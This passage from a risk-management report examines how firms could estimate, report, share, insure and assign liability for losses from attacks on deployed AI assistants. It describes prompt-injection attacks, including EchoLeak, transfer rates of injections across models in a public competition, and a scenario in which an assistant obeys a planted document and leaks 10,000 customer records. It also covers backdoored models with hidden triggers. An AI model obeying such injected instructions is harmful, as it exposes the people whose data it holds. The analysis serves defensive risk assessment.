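It is sensible for a security programme to exclude hallucination, but some of the other reasons for exclusion are more worrying. Five vendors cited results that researchers could not reproduce consistently, and two cited flaws that could not be patched. Both problems are normal in learned models, so these exclusions could keep real weaknesses out of the record. Even an accepted report may not be shared beyond the vendor. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, programmes that take jailbreak reports almost always require secrecy from the researcher,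 and each developer grades severity on its own scale.

### A form for attacks on models

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, from the same group as *Mind the Gap*, presents a taxonomy designed as a reporting form. Bieringer and colleagues based it on their definition of an AI security incident, which extends the OECD's definition of an AI incident. They record vulnerabilities and incidents separately and link them, because one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

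Both records begin with who is reporting and when the event happened. The vulnerability record then covers the model's type, version and intended use, the origin of its data, weights and code, the hardware, the standing instructions given to a generative model, and the method of attack. The incident record covers how people were actually using the system, who had access to what, which security measures were in place, whether the attacker got round them, and whether there is evidence of intent. The last group of fields covers laws broken, harm done, security properties affected and the chance that other systems have the same problem.

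A risk manager would find the fields on intent and security measures most useful. Data on intent would separate attacks from errors, which the surveys failed to do. Data on security measures would show which safeguards attackers defeat, but not how many attacks those safeguards stopped. The form lists "financial loss" as a type of harm but has no field for the amount.

In a trial on five incidents, agreement between human coders ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect. ChatGPT scored about 0.55. The human result is decent for a form with so much free text, but five incidents is a very small sample. The ChatGPT result is a reason not to use that version to fill in thousands of forms from press reports, though newer models may well do better.

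Bieringer and colleagues discuss the objections that the form is bureaucratic and that firms will not share what it requires. A more basic problem is that our firm could not complete much of the vulnerability record even if it wanted to. For example, only the provider knows where the model's training data came from.

The group reports that ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the taxonomy as the basis for a standard, but the two parts ETSI published in March 2026 don't appear to be based on it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a decentralised way for organisations to find one another's incident records. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a general record based on the OECD's structure, and its references don't include the taxonomy. ETSI also lists a third part, a "Security Container",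 where the taxonomy would fit, but no text of it appears to be public yet.

The general record would be a poor source for loss estimates. Only eight of its 30 fields are compulsory, and these do not include the date of the incident or the name and version of the product. An optional field for quantifying harm offers "economic losses" as a label, so a reporter would have to enter any sum as free text.

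The OECD framework also lacks information needed for security. *Safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI website, contrasts a camera that fails to recognise certain faces with people who alter their faces to get past it. In the second case, defenders need to know how easy the trick is and how many people know it, but the framework covers neither. The article recommends adding fields for security. An international standard in preparation, ISO/IEC 25870, closely follows the OECD framework. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, list 36 data elements, and the largest group describes the harm.

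### Who must report

Several laws now require reports of some AI or cyber incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | August 2026 on paper; December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
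| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | National response teams and ENISA | September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
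| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators in critical sectors | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | The cyber-security agency CISA | Once CISA's final rule takes effect |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, left that date unchanged but postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules start, Article 73 applies to hardly anyone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that even afterwards, listed systems that were on the market before December 2027 fall under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them.

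The reporting duty for general-purpose models is further along. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice spells out the deadlines, requiring signatories to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

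The Cyber Resilience Act is the most promising of the five for attacks on models, because its reporting duty covers exploited flaws instead of injuries. Under Article 71, that duty took effect on 11 September 2026, fifteen months before most of the Act's other requirements. Makers have 24 hours to send a first warning. The duty covers a successful prompt injection only if it counts as an exploited flaw in a product, and the vendors in Piao's study disagree on that question.

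SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for reporting. The theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. CIRCIA's threshold is lower, but its final rule is late. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

None of the EU or Californian rules requires a company to state what an incident cost it. CIRCIA comes closest, since operators must disclose any ransom they paid, and CISA's draft includes direct economic effects on operations among the things to describe. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of Article 73, and neither depends on knowing what an incident cost.

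Suppose again that an attacker uses our firm's assistant to take 10,000 customer records. A shop's support assistant isn't a high-risk system, the firm doesn't make software or models, and retail is not usually critical infrastructure, so the firm would probably not have to report the theft under any of the five. It would only have to notify a data protection authority or its customers under ordinary privacy law.

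A simpler system for filing reports would not change that. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, the European Parliament was still considering the draft in August 2026, and the draft allows at least 18 months to build the entry point.

### How many reports would be enough

Imagine that every firm did report, honestly and with costs. The amount of data needed follows from a short calculation. If losses occur independently, the random error in a count of *n* losses is about √*n*, or 1/√*n* as a share of the count. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that far in each direction. To know the frequency to within a quarter of its value, a firm therefore needs

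1.96 / √*n* = 0.25, so *n* = (1.96 / 0.25)² ≈ 62 losses.

If the true loss rate is 1% per system per year, it takes about 6,200 system-years to accumulate 62 losses. The number of system-years needed grows quickly if the firm wants to know more or if reporting is imperfect.

| Estimate, to within a quarter of its value | Losses needed | System-years at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 62 | 6,200 |
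| Frequency for each of three designs of assistant | 186 | 18,600 |
| Frequency, if firms report one loss in five | 310, of which firms report 62 | 31,000 |
| Annual loss expectancy | 385, each with its cost | 38,500 |

The third row works only if somebody knows what share of incidents is reported. The last row assumes that costs are as skewed as in the earlier database example, so it takes many cases to see enough of the very expensive ones.

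The rate also has to stay constant while the data are collected. A thousand firms with one assistant each would need just over six years, but by December 2026 ChatGPT had been available for only about four. For a risk that changes this fast, 6,200 firms reporting for one year would be far more useful than 1,000 reporting for six. This favours broad, compulsory reporting over voluntary reporting by a small group, however diligent.

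Some decisions need much less data. The $8,000 filter that halves the frequency of $500,000 losses pays for itself only if the firm would otherwise suffer those losses at a rate above 3.2% a year. Three losses in 300 system-years would put the upper end of the 95% range at about 2.9%, low enough to justify rejecting the filter. A few hundred comparable firms could supply that much data in a year, provided they reported every loss.

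Calculating an incident rate would also require reporting the years in which nothing happened. All five laws provide for collecting incident reports, but none provides for collecting the total number of years that systems have been in use. The EU's database of high-risk systems could eventually help a little, but it lists products, and one product may be running at ten firms or ten thousand. ETSI's record has an optional field for how widely a system is used, but its choices, which run from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment", are too coarse for calculating a rate.

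### Getting firms to share

Firms have good reasons not to report incidents. A report can frighten customers and help opposing lawyers. It may also expose a model or dataset that the firm regards as its main asset, and where no patch exists, it can show other attackers a method that still works. The reporting firm bears these risks, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest ways to make reporting less risky. A firm could work out the underlying cause of an incident and demonstrate it on a public model, leaving its own model and data out of the report. Firms could also release harmful inputs in batches to give providers time to prepare. The first idea depends on finding the cause, which the group concedes may be impossible. Neither idea does much about lawsuits or embarrassed customers, which confidentiality would address more directly.

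MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that runs the CVE list, opened a confidential scheme for AI incidents in October 2024. Organisations submit incidents through a website, and MITRE passes anonymised information to a community of contributors, so a firm gets information in return for its report and avoids publicity. The scheme works well for sharing attack methods but less well for estimating how often incidents occur, because firms that volunteer probably have better security teams than those that don't, and so notice more attacks and perhaps suffer fewer losses.

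Banks have pooled data on fraud, system failures and other operational losses since 2002 through an association called ORX. Members report the amount of each loss above €20,000 and receive the anonymised data from the whole pool. They had a strong incentive to join because new capital rules were about to require large banks to measure such losses. Firms that run AI assistants face no similar pressure. A pool for them would have to record the cost of each incident, as ORX does, along with how many assistants each member runs, on which model versions, and for how long.

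## How do shared models and suppliers upset the calculation?

The firm built very little of its support assistant. Other companies supply the training data, the model, the software libraries and the servers, and an attacker might reach the customer records through any of these parts. The firm can't inspect most of them well enough to estimate how often they will fail. Many other firms rely on the same parts, so a single failure could cause losses at all of them in the same week.

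### The value chain behind the assistant

These firms and parts make up the assistant's value chain. Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, traced the chain as far as a finished model and found that it needs two things ordinary software does not, a pipeline that collects and prepares data and specialised hardware. The assistant's chain is longer because the firm has also connected the assistant to documents and tools. The chain centres on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products are built.

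| Link | What an attacker could do | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant examples that make the model misbehave later | At best, a general description from the provider |
| Foundation model | Add a hidden trigger, steal the model, or find inputs that defeat its training | Its answers, and any test results the provider publishes |
| Hosting | Break into the servers or cut off the service | Outages and notices from the host |
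| Libraries | Put malicious code in a package, or exploit a known flaw | Names and versions on its own servers, but not on the provider's |
| Retrieved documents | Hide instructions in a message or attachment | Everything, though nobody reads it all |
| Connected tools | Misuse the assistant's access, or tamper with a tool's description | Its own permissions and logs, but little of an outside tool's code |

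The firm sees most at the end of the chain, where it does the work itself, and least at the beginning. It cannot rely on testing the finished model to expose earlier tampering. A poisoned model can behave normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, according to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies. The firm could try thousands of ordinary customer questions before launch without including the trigger.

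Retrieved documents are easier to inspect but also much easier to attack. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). In such attacks, the attacker can add data without being able to read what is already there, an ability that three Intel researchers call "contribute" in *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025). A customer who fills in a web form also contributes to an ordinary database, but well-written software treats the entry as data, whereas a language model may treat it as an instruction.

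### Inherited risk

When a firm buys a component, it inherits the component's risks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that defenders have no process for quantifying these risks, and propose one. For each bought component, the firm lists what an attacker might already be able to do to it and justifies any limits it assumes. It then compares the list with what known attacks require. To carry out a backdoor attack, for instance, an attacker must be able to add to the training data and later put the trigger into an input. Any customer can send the assistant an input, so the firm's estimate of its exposure depends on what it assumes about the provider's training data.

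Reasons to trust a part can include its provenance (a record of where it came from and who changed it), its producer's reputation, or wide adoption and study. For example, a buyer can reasonably trust an established AI company more than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site. The researchers also tried their method on a company assistant that retrieves internal documents. They found that the documents and the database the assistant searches were strongly protected, but judged that carefully worded prompts might get past the filter guarding the model.

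That result is useful for deciding where to work first, but it can't yet be used in a loss calculation, because the method lists what an attacker could do without estimating how likely it is. Two analysts could agree on the whole list and still put the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss at 0.1% and 5%, which would give annual loss expectancies of $500 and $25,000.

Wide adoption is also an awkward reason to trust a model. More people have looked for flaws in a popular model, but it is a more valuable target, and its failures affect more firms. Each buyer can therefore have more reason to trust a widely used component, even though it adds more to the losses that all its buyers could suffer together.

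Some of the risk that ML systems inherit from suppliers also affects systems without ML. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) used 854 ML code repositories to map known flaws to the software that other programs depend on. It found dense clusters of flaws around certain libraries and model-sharing sites that lacked effective ways to track problems and pass on patches. The dependencies behind the most severe flaws included TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the encryption library OpenSSL, and many systems without ML also use the last two. Like other counts of flaws, the map can't show how often attacks happen.

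### What correlation does to the total

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through their assistants. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year, whether or not the losses share a cause. What changes is how far the total strays from $10 million, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation:

standard deviation of the total = *L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*])

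Here *n* is the number of firms, *p* is each firm's chance of a loss and *L* is the size of the loss. The pairwise correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if the firms' losses are independent and 1 if they all lose in the same years.

| Pairwise correlation | Chance that one firm has a loss in a year when another does | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $3.1 million |
| 0.01 | 2% | $10.4 million |
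| 0.05 | 6% | $22.5 million |
| 1 | 100% | $99.5 million |

A correlation of 0.05 between firms' losses makes the total vary much more, because each firm shares that correlation with 999 others. Few firms would notice so small a correlation in their own records. Adding more firms to the pool doesn't help much. With 100,000 firms, the standard deviation is about 3% of the expected total if losses are independent, but more than twice the expected total at a correlation of 0.05, and it stays above that level however many firms join. This matters most to anyone who carries many firms' losses, such as an insurer.

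A single firm's expected loss is still $10,000 a year, provided that a loss costs the same when every firm has one at once. It may cost more, because specialist investigators will be busy and the provider may be unable to compensate all its customers.

Correlation also reduces what the firm can learn from other firms' experience. With a correlation of 0.05, a year of records from 1,000 firms gives about as precise an estimate of loss frequency as 20 independent system-years would. A year of records from 6,200 firms would be enough if losses were independent, but it is also equivalent to only about 20 independent system-years. The firm therefore needs reports from several years, even though the older ones may describe models that nobody uses any more.

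Even a correct pairwise correlation leaves the worst cases uncertain. The two examples below have the same 1,000 firms and the same correlation of 0.05. In one, a shared failure is extremely rare but hits every firm. In the other, it happens more often and hits about a fifth of them.

| | Rare failure that hits everyone | More frequent failure that hits a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total per year | $10 million | $10 million |
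| Standard deviation | $22.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Shared failure occurs | About once in 2,000 years | About once in 74 years |
| Loss when it occurs | $1 billion | About $200 million |
| Total exceeded in one year out of 100 | About $17 million | About $190 million |

An insurer would need eleven times as much money to cover a one-in-a-hundred-year loss in the second case as in the first, even though the average, standard deviation and correlation are the same. The insurer could hardly tell the two cases apart from a few years of data, because most years contain no shared failure.

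### Attacks and flaws that many firms share

Such correlations arise only if shared causes are common enough. A US counterintelligence note from about 2022 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) pointed to research showing that altered inputs that fool one image classifier often fool another with a different design.

Prompt injections that work on one model can also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material the models would read, such as emails, files and web pages. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on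 each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. In tasks where an injection hijacked GPT-5, it also hijacked another model 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for tasks where it hijacked DeepSeek-R1. A method that defeats the strongest model is therefore likely to work on its competitors, so choosing another provider gives a firm little protection from it.

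The competition probably overstates the problem somewhat, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and could adapt a trick that had worked on one model to the next. The models are also no longer current. But the organisers found one cluster of 63 nearly identical attacks, built around a fake simulation with a fake control panel, that worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. Reusing an attack like that takes very little effort.

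Firms that share a weakness won't necessarily suffer losses at the same time. The attacker has to get the text in front of each firm's assistant, and the assistant has to have access to something worth taking. The same attack often failed when the organisers repeated it on a model it had already worked on. So Leung and colleagues go too far when they write that, by construction, every insured firm using a failed model faces the conditions for a claim at the same time. For attacks, a shared model makes firms' losses positively correlated, but nobody has measured how strongly.

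A compromised library spreads more reliably, because its users install it themselves. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, attackers tampered with a published AI library in 2024, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software too. The same route could have delivered something more harmful, such as a program that copied customer records. However, a bad package only harms firms that install the affected version before someone withdraws it, so updating quickly, which normally protects a firm, makes it more exposed in this case.

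### The withdrawal of June 2026

Firms can also lose access to a shared model without an attack. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. The department's letter told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

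The export control order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the order caused uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July.

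If the firm's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have been without its model for the 19 days that Fable 5 was withdrawn. If the firm had estimated downtime from a record of 99.9% availability, it would have expected about nine hours a year. The withdrawal lasted about 50 times as long. Data on server failures could not have predicted it, because the cause was a government decision about the model itself.

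The episode belongs in a separate scenario from attacks and not in a count of AI security incidents, but it is good evidence of shared dependence. Every customer of the two models lost access at the same time, so the correlation for this kind of event was close to 1. Their losses would have varied much more. Cody notes that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere, so a firm that could move its assistant to another model in an afternoon would have lost little. Switching would have been harder for a firm that had spent months fitting its instructions and tools to Fable 5.

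A version of Leung and colleagues' paper dated 12 June, the day of the letter, lists regulatory withdrawal among the ways a provider could cause losses at many firms. The paper contrasts such events with hurricanes, where insurers can observe an outside trigger and measure its intensity, for example by wind speed. Insurers have no comparable measure for a model withdrawal.

### Do different models fail together?

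A firm might hope to limit its dependence by using two models, so that one catches the other's mistakes. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two systems fail on the same item:

chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The *p*s are the two failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures. Suppose the assistant obeys 2% of injected instructions, and a second model that screens the same messages misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.2% of attacks get past both. At a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds 1.26 percentage points, so 1.46% get past both. The screening model would then stop 27% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, instead of the 90% the firm expected.

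A correlation of 0.3 is in the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured when they tested whether 15 open-weight models accepted the same false claims. They used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate was slightly higher for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on the models having different developers.

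More accurate models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base design. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

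Larger groups of models also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs would suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails, for much the same reason that the two insurance cases above can share a correlation. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, with a 95% range of 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

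All four studies measured ordinary errors on questions with known answers. Attackers search for inputs that get past both models, so failures could be more correlated under attack than on honest questions. They could also be less correlated if the screening model has a much narrower job than the assistant. The firm can find out by running the same attacks on both models, several times each because the answers vary. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses five runs per question and calculates, from the cases where at least one model fails, the share where both do. This simple measure would suit the firm's test.

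### Component inventories and supplier audits

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's models, datasets and other parts, alongside the software bill of materials that already lists its libraries. When a library is reported compromised, a firm with a good inventory can check within minutes whether it runs the affected version. Without one, it may have to ask every supplier. If many firms shared their inventories with an insurer or regulator, the recipient could count how many depend on the same model or host, and so remove some of the guesswork about how correlated their risks are.

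An inventory can't show whether the listed parts are sound. A provider might record that it trained the model on a public dataset and supply a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. A matching checksum confirms that the provider's copy is identical to the published one, but it will still match if somebody poisoned the data before publication. The Australian guidance acknowledges this and says that fuller records of every change to a dataset are still being developed. Inventories also go out of date, and one that lists a hosted model only by its product name won't show that the provider has changed the version behind it.

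Supplier audits cover some of what a list leaves out. An auditor can check who has access to the model's weights, how the provider separates customers' data, how quickly it fixes flaws and whether it has practised responding to an incident. The guidance recommends contracts that include audit rights, limits on the use of customer data and continuity requirements. These terms also affect who pays for a loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate them, but a shop that spends a few hundred dollars a month on a standard service will probably have to accept the report the provider gives every customer.

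Good access controls make it less likely that an intruder will tamper with the model, but they are little help in predicting how it will respond to an unfamiliar prompt. The provider also has its own suppliers, and an audit may go no further than the first of them. If thousands of customers rely on one auditor's report, an error in that report becomes another shared cause of failure.

### A second provider

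The most direct protection against outages is a second model that can take over. Leung and colleagues accept this as an answer to concentration only if the spare capacity is real. The firm would need to have tested its instructions, tools and filters on the backup, which may handle order records differently even if its replies are polite. It would also need to know where the backup runs, because two providers that rent servers from the same cloud company can fail together. If most of Fable 5's customers had named the same alternative in June, that provider might not have had enough capacity for them all.

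Spreading firms across providers also reduces the swings in total losses, as long as the providers fail separately. If the 1,000 firms are divided equally among four providers, with a correlation of 0.05 between customers of the same provider and none between customers of different ones, the standard deviation falls from $22.5 million to $11.5 million. If attacks that work on one provider also work on others often enough to create a correlation of 0.03 between customers of different providers, the standard deviation falls only to $18.9 million.

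A backup also makes the assistant harder to secure. If both models can reach the customer records, the firm has two sets of suppliers to trust and two versions of the assistant to test whenever it changes a tool. The firm can limit the added risk by restricting what the backup can do, for example by letting it answer questions about delivery times but not look up individual orders. Customers would get poorer service during an outage, but an attacker could steal less data through the backup.

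## Who is liable when an attacked ML system causes a loss?

A leak of customer records through the support assistant might cost $500,000 in total, but how much of that the firm pays depends on the law and its contracts. The firm may be able to recover part of the loss from the model's provider, or it may have to compensate its customers, which would increase its loss. Legal uncertainty therefore makes loss magnitude uncertain, even when the firm knows exactly which records it lost.

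Recovering money from another company doesn't reduce the total loss. If the firm loses $500,000 and the provider pays it $60,000, the firm's loss falls to $440,000 and the provider loses $60,000. A database that listed the firm's original $500,000 and the provider's $60,000 as separate losses would count $60,000 twice.

### One attack and five parties

Suppose the firm hired a software company, the integrator, to connect the provider's model to the firm's help documents and customer records. An attacker uses a web form to add a document containing hidden instructions. When the assistant retrieves the document, it follows the instructions and sends 10,000 customers' records to the attacker.

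| Party | Part in the leak | What it could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Planted the document | The whole loss, if anyone can find the attacker and the attacker can pay |
| Model provider | Supplied a model that obeyed the hidden instructions | Damages to the firm under their contract, and possibly damages to customers |
| Integrator | Gave the assistant access to every customer's records | The same, though its mistake is easier to identify |
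| Deployer (the firm) | Held the records and ran the assistant | Its own costs, any fines and compensation to customers |
| Customer | Gave the firm personal data | Usually nothing |

The compensation could be the firm's largest cost or one of its smallest. If all 10,000 customers had a valid claim for $100, the firm would owe $1 million on top of its $500,000. If only one in twenty claimed, the compensation would be $50,000.

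### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. Software counts as a product however it reaches the user, including through the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The new EU rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a summary from the European Parliament. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially changes an older system can bring it under the new rules.

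Several companies can be manufacturers of the same assistant. The provider makes a component, the integrator builds the finished system, and the firm may count as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the system. A victim can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. The provider can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the integrator's design, such as a decision to let the assistant read every customer's records.

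A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A security weakness can make it defective, and a warning that the assistant "may make mistakes" would not change that. How much resistance to attack the public can expect from a language model is less clear. In the prompt injection competition, hidden instructions sometimes worked on even the most resistant model, so every assistant on the market is defective if people are entitled to one that never follows such instructions. A court that required only what good providers achieve would need to know what that is. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

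Under Article 13, an act by a third party such as an attacker must not reduce a company's liability to the victim when a defect also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the exploitation of a security weakness as an example. Liability can fall only if the victim was also at fault, for instance by neglecting to install an update.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they still control after the sale. A provider that can update its model can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after launch if a faulty update or a missing security update caused it. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence fits prompt injection badly because researchers have known about the problem for years, even though they can't fully prevent it. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

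A customer would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, but the directive helps. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs. The court must presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

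However, the directive does not cover the 10,000 customers' loss. It compensates only natural persons (human beings, not companies), and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Result of the same attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger obtains a customer's order history | No, because a data leak alone is not a covered loss |
| The firm spends $500,000 on investigators, notices and lost business | No, because the firm is a company and its loss is purely financial |
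| The assistant deletes a customer's private photographs | Yes, unless the customer can restore them at no cost |
| The assistant deletes a customer's business accounts | No, because the customer uses the data for work |
| The assistant gives dangerous advice and a customer is injured | Yes, if a defect caused the injury |
| A customer develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, since this counts as personal injury |

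The directive therefore leaves the firm's $500,000 estimate almost unchanged, but adds a small chance of a much larger loss if the assistant can delete private files or affect somebody's health. The firm can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes a victim, and national law may not set a ceiling either.

The directive could also produce some useful records. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. The judgments will be few and slow to arrive, and they will leave out settlements, but they should give the cause of the loss and sometimes an amount.

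### What is left to other laws

The customers whose records leaked would instead rely on data protection law, which the directive does not change. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation when an infringement of it harms them. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. The organisation can't escape liability just because hackers caused the harm. The court also accepted that fear of the data being misused can count as harm. Our firm would therefore need to keep evidence of why it gave the assistant access to so many records and how it tested the assistant.

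A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue under national fault law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but later withdrew it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Customers would still have had to show fault, but they would have had less to prove about how the model worked.

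The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop its proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

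National courts therefore have to decide, under their own rules, what counts as careless AI security, how much a claimant must prove and whether an attacker's crime excuses the company that failed to stop it. They must also decide whether claimants can recover purely financial losses. German tort law allows claims for such losses only on limited grounds when they result from carelessness, while French law has no general bar. A firm that sells in both countries could owe different amounts of compensation for the same leak.

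Even the common rules may take effect at different times in different countries. The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Five days before that deadline, the Austrian government had still not sent its bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive normally gives people no direct claim against a private company until national law puts it into effect, so some victims could lose their claims because of the delay.

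### Negligence without a settled standard

In the United States, the same leak would mainly raise questions of negligence. A customer would have to show that the firm owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. No comprehensive federal law covers harm from AI, so plaintiffs rely on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects this to produce inconsistent results across jurisdictions. Attempts to pass general software liability laws have mostly failed in the US, but *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that no law shields software from tort claims either.

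Duty is already hard to establish. Lawfare describes a general duty to avoid physically harming other people or their property, with narrower duties for other kinds of injury. A leaked order history is neither a physical injury nor damage to property. Some state courts have nevertheless allowed claims over stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that an employer had to take reasonable care of employee records on its networked computers, and that the employees could sue over purely financial losses. Courts in other states may decide differently.

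To decide whether the firm was careless, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand gave this idea its best-known form in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge:

a party is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. If a precaution only lowers the probability, a court compares *B* with the reduction in *P* × *L*. This is nearly the same calculation the firm makes when it considers buying a filter, and it needs the same missing data. Two losses in 100 system-years were too few to show whether the $8,000 filter was worth buying, so a court with only that evidence couldn't tell whether leaving it out was careless or sensible.

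Courts often avoid such calculations by asking what careful companies in the industry do. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI security offers little help here. A model's creator can argue that it had no settled best practice to follow. This argument is likely to weaken as standards mature. It was always weaker for the firm than for the provider, because a firm doesn't need a new standard for language models to see the danger of letting a public chat program read every customer's file.

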